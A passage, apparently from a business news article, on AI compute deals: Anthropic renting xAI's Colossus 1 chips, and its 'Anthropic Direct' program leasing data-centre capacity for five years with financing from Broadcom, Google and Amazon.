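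The success of these two tenants also makes it harder for others to do the same. When Anthropic rented Colossus 1, use of the chips passed from one leading developer to another. xAI had less use for them because its own models were behind. Anthropic could pay up to $15 billion a year for that site and part of a second one, an offer few startups could have matched.

Anthropic is now trying to depend less on its competitors through its Anthropic Direct program. Forlini reports that outside partners will find the land and power and run the data centers, while Anthropic will lease the computing capacity for five years for a total of $125.2 billion, excluding interest. During the lease, no cloud company can reassign the chips to its own products. But Anthropic must pay the rent even if its sales fall, and it still needs other companies' money. Broadcom is its largest infrastructure partner in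 2026, with up to $42 billion of potential financing, followed by Google with $20 billion and Amazon with $15 billion.
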